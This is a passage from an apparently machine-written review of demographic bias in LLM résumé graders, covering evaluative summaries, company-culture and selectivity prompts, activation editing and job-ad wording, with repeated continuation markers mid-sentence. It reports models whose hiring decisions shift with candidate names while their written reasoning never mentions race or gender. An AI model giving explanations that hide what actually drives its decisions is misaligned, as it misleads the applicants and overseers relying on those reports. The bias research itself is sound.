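The question would shrink the gap in GLM-5.1, so saying it "reduces bias" there would be accurate about the gap's size, but Black candidates would lose callbacks relative to White candidates in all three models. An instruction that doubled GLM-5.1's gap to −3.20 would amplify an advantage for Black candidates, though many readers would take "amplifies" to mean a larger advantage for White candidates. A study should therefore name the group that gains.

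Opposite gaps can also cancel out in an average. Suppose women score 2.7% lower than men in male-dominated occupations and 2.7% higher in an equally large set of female-dominated ones. If a fit instruction doubles both gaps, to −5.4% and +5.4%, the average gap stays at zero, so the average framing effect is also zero. An auditor who looked only at the average would miss that the instruction had doubled the disadvantage of women in the first set and of men in the second.

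An instruction could also shift scores by one percentage point towards men everywhere. The gaps would then become −3.7% and +1.7%, wider in one set and narrower in the other. Role congruity theory gives a reason to expect a less even shift, in which a question about agency would disadvantage women most in jobs that people think of as masculine.

Measuring the effect separately for each occupation takes a lot of data. The PNAS study's 35,280 résumés amount to 60 for each combination of occupation and model. If half of those are for women and scores have a standard deviation of eight points, the gap in a single occupation has a standard error of about two points, which is close to the 1.9-point gap. Scoring matched copies of each résumé would reduce that error. Researchers can also group occupations by their share of women, provided they choose the groups before seeing the scores.

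## Grading the résumé compared with grading an evaluative summary

Employers can change what an LLM grader reads as well as the instructions they give it. Nghiem and colleagues compared grades based on the résumé with grades based on a model-written summary that ends by explaining how well the candidate suits the job. With the summary, average differences between demographic groups nearly disappeared. But when the grader read only the closing explanation, the same candidate's scores varied more when the name changed.

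The graders rated competence, agency and fit in every condition, and only the text they graded changed. The experiment therefore shows the effect of grading text that already contains a judgment of fit. It doesn't test whether asking about fit produces a larger gap than a plain screening instruction.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with synthetic career histories modelled on anonymised real résumés. They filled in each job with one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social task description from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Every candidate had a bachelor's degree. This gave them 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles. They drew the tasks up to five times to produce 5,118 versions, and matched each version with three real job postings.

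Each version appeared under eight names, one for each combination of gender and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The first names came from lists of 40 per group, but each racial group had only one surname: Schwartz, Washington, Vazquez or Yang. Part of a racial gap could therefore be a response to that particular surname.

Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B) summarised every version in four sentences. The first three sentences could use only facts from the résumé. The fourth was evaluative and had to explain how the candidate's experience fitted the posting. The models had to leave out the name and write "the applicant" and "they" instead. Each prompt ran twice with different random seeds, for a total of 5,118 versions × 3 postings × 8 names × 4 models × 2 runs = 982,656 summaries. The researchers dropped summaries in the wrong format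 and incomplete sets of eight, which left 928,568.

For the grading stage, the researchers took 5,000 sets of eight. Within a set, only the name differed, while the résumé, posting and seed stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma graded each set from the résumé, from the evaluative sentence alone and from the full four-sentence summary. The résumé had the candidate's name at the top, but almost all of the summaries left it out, so in those the name could affect the grade only through the first model's wording. The main results concern summaries by Gemma, whose evaluative sentences changed most with the name. The researchers repeated the grading with summaries by GPT-4o-mini.

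### How names changed the wording

Summaries for different groups had almost the same average length and emotional tone. A fact-checking model rated most of their factual sentences as well supported by the résumés. One of the researchers reviewed 50 sentences that the model had flagged and found that 40 were faithful paraphrases and only three contained invented facts.

The evaluative sentences varied more. Nghiem and colleagues used a classifier to rate how agentic each sentence was on a scale from 0 to 1. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), which tests language models for bias in such wording, associates agentic language with speaking assertively, influencing others and initiating tasks, and communal language with caring for and helping people.

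Small changes in wording could change this rating a lot. For a chief executive post, Llama's sentence about a candidate with an Asian woman's name mentioned directing staff, working with the board and communicating with stakeholders. The classifier rated it 0.08. With a Black man's name on the same résumé, the sentence mentioned staff management, organisational development and fiscal accountability, and was rated 0.90. The researchers chose this example from the most extreme cases. A human reader might not find the first sentence much less agentic, since directing staff is a form of leadership.

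To separate the effect of names from run-to-run noise, the researchers set a threshold that only 5% of same-name reruns exceeded. For the most affected pairs of groups, name changes exceeded it almost 10% of the time with Gemma, about 9% with Llama and 7.5% with Qwen. With GPT-4o-mini the figure was about 5%, so changing the name made little more difference than rerunning the prompt.

These changes went in both directions. Even in the most affected pairs, the two groups' average agency ratings differed by no more than about 0.002. Keita and colleagues also found little average effect when they asked models for short written recommendations. They changed the name, honorific and pronouns and kept the other descriptive words fixed. Only one of 16 comparisons of warm and agentic adjectives was statistically significant, although opposite changes for individual candidates can cancel out in such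 averages.

In Gemma's summaries, the large changes occurred at 1.77 times the rerun rate in comparisons involving Hispanic women's names and 1.60 times in those involving Black men's. If the grades showed the same difference between groups, Hispanic women's grades would be slightly less predictable but no lower on average, an example of what Wang and colleagues call spread bias.

### Smaller gaps between groups

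The table gives the average fit scores from GPT-4o-mini, using Gemma's summaries. The last row comes from unrounded averages.

| Name group | Résumé | Evaluative sentence | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 5.50 | 6.30 | 6.96 |
| White women | 5.55 | 6.32 | 6.97 |
| Black men | 5.58 | 6.30 | 6.96 |
| Black women | 5.66 | 6.32 | 6.97 |
| Hispanic men | 5.58 | 6.30 | 6.96 |
| Hispanic women | 5.66 | 6.31 | 6.97 |
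| Asian men | 5.52 | 6.28 | 6.95 |
| Asian women | 5.54 | 6.28 | 6.95 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When the grader read the résumé, Black and Hispanic women scored highest and White men lowest. Women scored 0.02 to 0.08 points higher than men in every racial group. GPT-4o-mini also favoured Black candidates and women in Gao and colleagues' callback experiment, which used a very different prompt. The differences were close to zero when the grader read the evaluative sentence or the full summary instead of the résumé. They were just as small when GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, with the spread falling from 0.17 to 0.02 in both conditions.

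The summaries also raised everyone's scores, from an average of 5.6 with the résumé to 6.3 with the evaluative sentence and 7.0 with the full summary. This may be because the summarising model had to explain how the candidate's experience matched the job. The higher average probably does not explain the smaller gaps, because the scores stayed well below the maximum of 10.

The researchers tested for group differences with the Kruskal–Wallis test. It ranks all the scores and calculates a statistic, H, that rises as the groups' average ranks move apart. With eight groups, H is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 14.1. A uniform rise in scores doesn't affect it. These are the values for the sets with Gemma's summaries:

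| Text graded | Grader | Competence | Agency | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 31.4 | 49.0 |
| Résumé | Gemma | 12.7 | 51.3 | 19.1 |
| Evaluative sentence | GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 17.7 | 8.2 |
| Evaluative sentence | Gemma | 17.2 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Full summary | GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Full summary | Gemma | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

When GPT-4o-mini graded the evaluative sentences from its own summaries, no test was significant, and every p-value was above 0.50. Nghiem and colleagues report this for GPT-4o-mini as a grader without limiting it to those summaries. For Gemma's summaries, five of the six tests on the evaluative sentence were significant, including two with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. When Gemma graded its own evaluative sentences, H for fit fell only from 19.1 to 16.5, and H for competence rose, so there is weaker evidence in this case that the evaluative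 sentence alone shrinks group differences. With the full summary, the differences shrank for both graders and all three criteria.

Low values of H do not prove that the groups scored equally. The eight groups contain the same résumés, but the test treats them as separate samples, so it counts differences between résumés as background variation. If eight separate samples had no real differences, H would average about 7, but every value for the full summary is below 2. A test that compared each résumé only with its own copies would detect small gaps better. Still, a gap of 0.02 points on a ten-point scale would rarely change a decision.

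### Competence, agency and fit

The résumé rows of the same table are the experiment's closest comparison of different questions about the same text. Group differences were strongest for fit when GPT-4o-mini was the grader and for agency when Gemma was, and they were weakest for competence with both. The same order appeared in the second group of sets, which the researchers used for GPT-4o-mini's summaries.

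We would expect that pattern if vague criteria or trait words leave more room for associations with a name. But all the effects were tiny, with the name group accounting for at most about 0.14% of the variation in ranks. The researchers also did not test whether the differences between criteria were larger than chance would produce. H also depends on how widely the résumés differ on a criterion. If candidates' competence scores are more spread out than their fit scores, the same raw gap produces a lower H for competence.

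The three scores also came from a single response, so the competence score can't replace one from a plain prompt, and the same problem applies to the four criteria of Hoffstedde and colleagues. The fit score came third, so the first two could influence it. A proper test of framing would ask for each score in a separate prompt and include a plain screening instruction.

Fit scores favoured women on average. Women could still have scored lower than men for masculine jobs, as role congruity theory predicts, because the averages cover many kinds of jobs. The researchers report how strongly agency scores differed between groups, but not the group averages, so it isn't clear which groups benefited.

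### Whether removing the name explains the smaller gaps

A grader can't respond directly to a name that isn't in the text it grades. This alone could explain why the gaps nearly disappeared in the summary conditions, whatever assessment of fit the summaries contained.

*Beyond the Name* supports this explanation. When models scored résumés without names on a 100-point scale, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points. That limit equals about 0.013 points on a ten-point scale, less than a tenth of the 0.17-point spread Nghiem and colleagues found with named résumés. The two experiments used different résumés, and *Beyond the Name* warns that such scores may be too coarse to reveal faint effects. But its result suggests that hiding the name can be enough to make group gaps very small, even without an evaluative summary.

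Two more conditions, which Nghiem and colleagues did not test, would separate the explanations. In the first, the grader would read the résumé without the name, and in the second, it would read the summary with the name put back at the top. If the gaps disappeared in the first condition and returned in the second, the evaluative wording would have had little effect on them. If they stayed small in the second condition, the summary itself would be the reason, perhaps because its explanation of fit gives the grader less to infer.

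### Larger differences for the same candidate

The second main result is about individual candidates. The table shows the range of each candidate's fit scores and the flip rate at a pass mark of 6, again using Gemma's summaries.

| Grader | Text graded | Average range | Sets with a range of 2 or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
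| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, two randomly chosen names would lead to different decisions for about 56 of every 1,000 candidates if it graded the résumé and about 88 if it graded the evaluative sentence.

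The range doubled with Gemma as the grader but rose by only 40% with GPT-4o-mini, although Nghiem and colleagues describe it as roughly doubling. Differences of two points or more became about two and a half times as common with both graders, while they describe the rate as tripling. With GPT-4o-mini, the full summary's range was slightly lower than the résumé's, although they place the summary between the other two conditions. The large increase occurs when the grader has only the evaluative sentence, so an employer whose grader reads the whole summary should expect little or no increase in instability on average.

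The flip rates are hard to compare because the pass mark of 6 is slightly above the average score for résumés, slightly below the average for evaluative sentences and a full point below the average for full summaries. Fewer candidates are likely to score near the pass mark when graded on full summaries, which by itself lowers the flip rate. An employer who interviews a fixed share of applicants would use a higher mark for full summaries and might see more flips than the table shows.

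It is also unclear how much of the extra instability comes from the names. The eight résumés are identical apart from the name, but the first model wrote each summary separately, so the summaries would differ somewhat even if every candidate had the same name. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average range rose from 0.54 with the résumé to 0.80 with the evaluative sentence. Ordinary variation in the writing probably accounts for most of that rise, because the wording of GPT-4o-mini's summaries changed about as much between reruns as between names.

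Changing the name altered the wording of Gemma's summaries more than a rerun did, so names probably account for part of the wider range. To measure how much, the researchers would need to compare that range with the range across eight runs under one name, as Morla and colleagues recommend. They don't report a same-name range for the grades.

In the sets whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency, no group was especially likely to receive the highest or lowest score from GPT-4o-mini, so an audit of group averages would miss the instability. Nghiem and colleagues still consider the process unfair, because a candidate's score can change when only the name does. If rerunning the model with the same name can change the score just as much, the problem is broader than demographic bias, since any candidate's score may depend on which summary the model happened to write.

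### Agency wording and disagreement over fit

To connect the wording with the grades, the researchers compared all 28 pairs of names in each set, using grades of Gemma's evaluative sentences. They measured subjectivity, meaning how opinionated the wording is, as well as agency, and fitted this equation:

|difference in fit| = a + b₁ × |difference in subjectivity| + b₂ × |difference in agency|

Agency here is the classifier's rating of the sentence from 0 to 1, not the grader's score for the candidate. The estimated b₂ was 1.41 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 2.42 with Gemma. If two sentences have agency ratings of 0.8 and 0.3, the equation predicts that their fit scores will be further apart than if the ratings were equal, by 0.7 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 points with Gemma.

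Differences that large are unusual. Even for the pairs of groups whose wording changed most, the average difference in agency was just under 0.05, which adds only about 0.07 points to the disagreement over fit with GPT-4o-mini and 0.12 with Gemma. The constant a was larger, at 0.23 and 0.18 respectively, so most of the average disagreement occurs even when the two sentences have equal agency and subjectivity ratings. The equation explains 9% of the variation in disagreement with GPT-4o-mini and 17% with Gemma.

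The equation uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show that the more agentic sentence received the higher fit score. It also doesn't account for how different the two sentences were overall. In 77% of Gemma's same-name reruns, the agency rating did not change, which suggests that the model often repeated the sentence word for word. Identical sentences have no difference in agency and should receive the same or nearly the same fit score, while different sentences may differ in both. A mixture of identical and different pairs would make b₂ positive even if agency had no influence on the grade.

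Agentic wording also tends to come with different facts. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o-mini mentioned project management and system implementation under one name and user consultation under another. A grader could reasonably consider the first more relevant to the job. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher could write more and less agentic versions of the same sentence, with the same facts, and check which scores higher.

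### The evaluative sentence as an anchor

An evaluative sentence might still influence the grade when factual sentences come before it. To examine this, Nghiem and colleagues selected the 10% of sets in which Gemma's evaluative sentences varied most in agency. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini gave fit scores at least two points apart within a set.

| Text graded | Sets with the most variable agency wording | Other sets |
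|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Evaluative sentence | 33.9% | 12.1% |
| Full summary | 15.2% | 5.1% |

The differences between the résumé figures could easily be due to chance, so these candidates were not unusually hard to grade. In the most variable sets, large differences were about twice as common with the full summary as with the résumé, and a little less than half as common as with the evaluative sentence alone. The researchers conclude that the evaluative sentence acts as an anchor, an initial judgment that pulls later ones towards it, and that the factual sentences weaken this pull without removing it. They also write that the effect persists when the grader has the full résumé, but the grader in this condition had only the four-sentence summary.

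Some of the disagreement could also come from the facts the model selected. The factual sentences varied between names too, and a model that emphasises different tasks in its first three sentences is likely to write a different fourth. The researchers could have checked this by grading the factual sentences alone, or by keeping them fixed and replacing only the last sentence. The pattern was also weak in GPT-4o-mini's summaries, where large differences occurred in 7.8% of the most variable sets and 6.1% of the others.

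Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the text fixed. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had chosen this score at random, so it held no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave grades that were 0.03 to 0.71 points lower on average. In the case where the researchers tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier information reduced the effect.

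This makes it more plausible that a previous judgment can influence an LLM grader, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Gemma-2-9B, one of the two graders in the hiring experiment, lowered its grades by only 0.07 points. In the cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, changing the earlier score made little difference, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the sign that the text had already failed. The result may not apply to a favourable sentence about a candidate's fit, which contains no score or record of failure.

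### Repeated runs as a warning sign

Most of the sets in which a new name sharply changed the wording were also unstable when the name stayed the same. The researchers called a set unstable between names if at least one of its 28 name pairs exceeded their threshold for a large change, and unstable between runs if at least one of its eight names exceeded it when they ran the same prompt again. Depending on the model and on whether they measured agency or subjectivity, 72% to 88% of the sets that were unstable between names were also unstable between runs, compared with 18% to 21% of all sets.

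Because of this overlap, an employer may be able to triage candidates without knowing or guessing anyone's race or gender. It would run the same prompt several times for each candidate and send the case to a human reviewer if the summaries or scores disagreed. Nghiem and colleagues similarly propose human review for candidates whose evaluative sentence has extreme ratings or whose graders strongly disagree.

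The overlap probably overstates how well repeated runs would flag candidates whose summaries change with the name, because both measures use the same 16 summaries. One odd summary will differ from its own rerun and from the summaries under other names, which makes the set unstable by both measures. A fairer test would use one batch of runs to flag candidates and a separate batch to check whether the wording changes with the name.

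Real candidates also have one name each, so an employer can't rerun the grading under eight names. The threshold is set so that about 5% of same-name reruns exceed it, while agency scores are unstable between names in at least 26% of sets. Even if all those reruns were in unstable sets, rerunning each candidate once would identify at most 0.05 / 0.26, or 19%, of the unstable sets. More runs or a lower threshold would identify more of them but require more computing or human review.

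The wording was generally less stable for candidates with more jobs. Among candidates with the same number of jobs, it tended to be more stable when the résumé was longer or their previous work matched the posting better. This is consistent with the idea that thin evidence leaves more room for interpretation, but it doesn't show which group benefits when the wording varies. Most of the occupations with the least stable wording involved leadership, decision-making or dealing with people.

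### Real résumés and newer models

Nghiem and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on bias in real hiring, because their synthetic résumés lack differences in writing style that may be linked to gender or race. Keita and colleagues show how such differences can reach a summary. They kept the name fixed and changed descriptive words associated with women to words associated with men. In three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, the share of agentic adjectives in the written recommendation rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, partly because the models repeated the new words.

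Leaving the name out of a summary would not remove such differences, so real applications might show a larger group gap than the synthetic ones did. But real résumés can be more detailed, and the more detailed synthetic résumés tended to have more stable summaries. Bias in real hiring could therefore be larger or smaller than these estimates.

The age of the models also matters, since all four date from 2024. In three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant Black–White gap in hiring scores after correcting for multiple tests. If a grader shows no group gap on résumés, switching to summaries can't reduce one, but it could still make individual scores less stable. To test for this, an employer would need to grade several summaries written under the same name as well as summaries written under different names.

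## Adding culture and selectivity language to the prompt

Screening prompts often describe the employer as well as the job. In *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models given a simple prompt approved nearly equal shares of Black and White candidates. When the researchers added a company's name, office locations and text from its careers page, the same models favoured Black candidates, by almost 12 percentage points in one case, and usually favoured women too. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) also added culture-fit language, but found that race and gender gaps stayed very small.

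### Company details

Karvonen and Marks used real résumés, mostly from IT workers, and changed the names and pronouns to signal that each candidate was a Black or White man or woman. The model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. The published rates are consistent with about 220 to 240 decisions per group for each prompt.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias:

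1. A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A plea to keep demographic characteristics out of the decision, which ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them.
3. A request to look for hidden assumptions and to check whether a missing requirement was really necessary.
4. A long argument for judging on evidence, with a warning against favouring any group even with good intentions.

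The simple prompt mentions fairness, so it isn't quite a plain screening instruction, and the experiment can't show what effect company details have in a prompt that doesn't mention fairness.

In the main realistic version, the prompt described mid-level IT jobs at Meta in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle. It then quoted at length from the company's careers page on themes such as moving fast and being direct, and instructed the model to keep this culture in mind. The table averages the results over the four anti-bias instructions. Negative gaps mean more approvals for Black candidates or for women.

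| Model | Approved, simple | Approved, Meta | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.3 | −6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | −1.1 | −8.9 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
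| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | −0.5 | −8.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | −1.1 | −6.6 | −3.8 | −6.1 |

The race gap was below 2 points in every model with the simple prompt. The Meta text raised it to between 6 and 9 points in the three commercial models and above 10 in two of the open models. The gender gaps were mostly smaller, and GPT-4o already favoured women with the simple prompt.

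The choice of anti-bias instruction made a large difference, but its effect varied by model. Mistral Small's race gap with the Meta text was 4 points under the second instruction and 13 to 15 points under the other three. In Gemini, the second instruction produced one of the larger gaps, at 11 points.

Approval rates also fell in every model, which would widen the gaps by itself because more candidates end up near the cut-off. If each decision comes from a bell-shaped underlying score, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates roughly tripled, from about 0.09 to 0.30 standard deviations, while the gap in percentage points grew sixfold. If the preference had stayed at 0.09, the lower approval rate would still have produced a gap of about 3.5 points. By the same calculation, the lower approval rate accounts for only 1.7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 8.9 points.

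### Reasoning first, and a top-10% rule

The researchers next had models write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. They then added a selectivity rule to that version, telling the model that there were more than 200 applicants for 10 interviews and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. The table gives the race gap with the Meta text, followed by the approval rate.

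| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with selectivity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −8.4 (49%) | −0.1 (87%) | −7.4 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | −6.6 (59%) | −3.8 (80%) | −4.6 (20%) |
| Claude | −8.9 (68%) | −2.4 (84%) | −7.8 (62%) |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning removed the race gap and the selectivity rule brought it back. Gemini's results fit this conclusion well. GPT-4o kept more than half of its gap when it reasoned first, and it favoured Black candidates under all four anti-bias instructions. The Claude row mixes two models, with Claude Sonnet 4 in the first column and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other two. Sonnet 4 had rejected almost every candidate under the selectivity rule.

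None of the models approved only the top 10% of applicants. Each graded one résumé at a time and couldn't rank the applicants, so the rule worked as a general request to be strict. GPT-4o became much stricter than the other two. Under the third anti-bias instruction, it approved 6.3% of men and 12.6% of women, an impact ratio of 0.5.

In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers wrote that adding a selectivity rule commonly moved gaps from about 2% to 10% in some scenarios, and had no strong guess why. The position of the cut-off partly explains the increase, because a preference that produces a 2-point gap when a model approves 95% of candidates would produce a gap of about 8 points if it approved 50%. But this can't explain Gemini's gap, which was close to zero when the model reasoned first and approved 87%.

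The models' explanations didn't reveal the gaps. The researchers checked more than 1,000 responses with keyword searches and a second model, and found none that mentioned race or gender as a reason. These included responses to 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the name. In one case, the model approved a military IT worker named Tamika Williams because it judged her skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because of the military and government background. This resembles the shifting criteria in Uhlmann and Cohen's police-chief experiment, although a single pair could also differ because of run-to-run noise.

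### Which part of the company text mattered

Meta's culture page included a passage about bringing together people from varied backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour Black candidates and women. When the researchers deleted that passage, the gaps were similar in size, so the effect evidently did not require explicit diversity language. The prompt still contained a few general phrases about serving everyone, as well as the anti-bias instructions. Descriptions of Palantir and General Motors produced gaps in the same direction.

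The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of culture-fit wording, because the researchers added the company name, locations and culture text at the same time. A commenter on the website LessWrong suggested that the name might matter most, if models have learned to associate certain companies with favouring particular groups. One of the researchers found this plausible, but noted that it wouldn't explain the effect of the selectivity rule.

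The prompts also contained almost no job requirements, because the résumés covered such different skills that most candidates would have poorly matched any single detailed job description. Without requirements to check, a model has to rely more on the company text, so a normal job advertisement might weaken that text's influence.

Changing the employer context doesn't always change a demographic gap. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes an audit of teacher hiring in which differences of a few percentage points persisted when the researchers changed the school district from diverse to predominantly White.

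To find out which element matters, a researcher could run the same résumés through eight prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the company name, the locations and the culture text. A ninth prompt with neutral text of the same length, perhaps about the office building, would show whether a longer prompt alone changes the gap.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since the anti-bias instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the model represents race and gender internally. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. The method, affine concept editing, works on these numbers:

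1. Run the model on simple synthetic prompts that differ in the demographic group they mention, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference is a direction along which the model's internal state separates the groups. Scale it to length one and call it u. Do this once for race and once for gender.
3. Set a neutral value, b, for each direction.
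4. While the model grades a résumé, move every activation v to the neutral value along both directions:

v′ = v − (v·u_race − b_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

Here v·u is the activation's position along a direction. Suppose the position along the race direction is 4 with one name and −2 with another, and the neutral value is 1. The edit subtracts 3 from the first and adds 3 to the second, so both end at 1. If the two directions are at right angles, the rest of the activation doesn't change. Setting the position to zero worked in two of the models but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

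With the Meta text, editing brought the average race gap to within 1 point of zero in all four open models. The race direction came from prompts with explicit demographic signals, but editing also reduced the race gap when the researchers removed names and signalled race through attendance at a historically Black college. The largest average gap there fell from 7.6 points to about 2. Results under single anti-bias instructions varied more, and one gender gap was still 5.4 points after editing.

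The researchers measured how much performance declined using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores fell by less than half a point in Gemma-2 and Mistral Small, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

MMLU doesn't test hiring judgment, and the approval rates suggest that editing sometimes changed more than the response to names.

| Model, with the Meta text | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
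|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |

In Mistral Small, the gap closed because Black candidates lost approvals. In Gemma-3 12B, both groups' approval rates ended well above what either had been before, so the edit also made the model more lenient. An employer would need to check that an edited model still separates strong candidates from weak ones.

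The method requires access to the model's weights. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that employers using Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini through an online interface don't have that access. The researchers didn't compare the method with further training on unbiased decisions, which also requires access to the model but might achieve the same result.

### An attempt to provoke bias

*Minimal But Conditional* examined three models that were current in July 2026, one of them open-weight. It began with a positive control, in which the models judged candidates who differed in quality, a difference any working grader must pick up. Their judgments reflected it, so they weren't giving everyone similar marks.

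The next tests used weaker candidates, a looser prompt and culture-fit language of the kind employers use, to try to make bias appear. Race and gender gaps stayed very small throughout. The open-weight model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status.

The only systematic preference was for candidates who appeared more experienced. Most of it came from how the résumés were constructed, not from bias against an age group, but a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. Loosening a prompt can therefore create a preference even in models whose race and gender gaps barely change.

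The positive control tests whether the model can tell a strong candidate from a weak one, but a model that passes may still have a name effect too small for the experiment to detect. A second control could introduce a known gap, for example by instructing the model to favour women slightly, and check that the analysis finds it.

### Why the results might differ

Newer models may respond less to company and culture text. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant Black–White gap in three newer models. Gender gaps have been more persistent. In the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured women almost as strongly as the older GPT-4o (d_z = 0.34 versus 0.38). The use of newer models is therefore a better explanation for the missing race gap than for the missing gender gap.

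The form of the answer could also matter. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that women scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a cut-off in the middle of the distribution would turn that small advantage into a gap of about 6 percentage points in pass rates. Comparing candidates side by side can also change the result. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found a negligible gender gap when models rated each CV separately.

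Weakening the candidates was a sensible way to look for bias, since a name influences borderline cases most. But it helps only if the weaker candidates are near the cut-off. If they fall well below it, the model rejects them under every name and the gap disappears.

Sample size is less likely to explain the whole disagreement. If the two names receive different decisions on 15% of résumés, an experiment with 240 matched pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. It would usually detect a 9-point gap but could easily miss a 2-point gap. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,440 pairs. Even in a small experiment, gaps as large as Mistral Small's would be unlikely to look very small under several conditions.

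The fairness reminders may be the most important difference. Karvonen and Marks included one in every prompt, and another reader on LessWrong suggested that such reminders encourage models to favour minorities. The reminders had little effect in the simple setting, so they can't be the whole cause, but they might combine with company details to produce a gap that neither would produce alone. Running the Meta prompts with and without the reminders, on both the 2025 and 2026 models, would test both this explanation and the one about newer models.

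### Wording in the job advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed the wording of the job advertisement and kept the grader's instruction fixed. Six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Instead of including a résumé, the prompt gave the candidate's gender or race and stated that no other background was available. The researchers acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effects.

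The gender test compared 20 advertisements full of agentic words such as "dominant" and "decisive" with 20 that used communal words such as "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 with the agentic advertisements and 7.53 with the communal ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. The job titles also differed, ranging from regional director to receptionist, but the pattern remained when the models were given only the descriptions and disappeared when they were given only the titles.

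Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret this as a penalty for women under agentic wording. But women scored only 0.13 points below men with the agentic advertisements, and 0.42 points above them with the communal ones. Most of the difference between the two conditions is an advantage for women in communal jobs. The study had no neutral advertisements, so we can't tell which wording changed the scores. The change was statistically significant for women and not for men, but the researchers didn't test whether the two changes differed. A rough calculation from their effect sizes puts that difference at two to three standard errors, if all the scores are treated as independent, and its direction agrees with role congruity theory.

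For race, the researchers wrote two descriptions for each of 20 jobs. One used inclusive language and often explicitly welcomed underrepresented groups. The other used what they call coded exclusion, with phrases about polish, tradition and blending into the existing culture.

| Candidate | Inclusive | Coded exclusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
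| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Black candidates' scores fell most. On average, the exclusionary wording almost erased their 1.29-point advantage over White candidates, though they still scored slightly higher. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under coded exclusion. The advantage under inclusive wording is ambiguous because a recruiter could reasonably recommend a job more strongly to a Black candidate when the advertisement invites Black applicants, without considering that candidate better qualified.

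The models had to match a job to a person, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi caution that the result may not apply to screening applicants for a job. Résumés can also contain agentic wording. When Keita and colleagues replaced female-coded descriptors in the résumé, such as "empathetic", with male-coded ones, such as "decisive", salary estimates rose in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tested. An experiment on the effect of asking about agency therefore needs to keep the wording of both the advertisement and the résumé the same.

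## Asking for different judgments of the same candidate

An LLM grader can favour women in hiring but men in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models from 2023 and early 2024 three questions about identical résumés. On average, the models rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but offered them less money.

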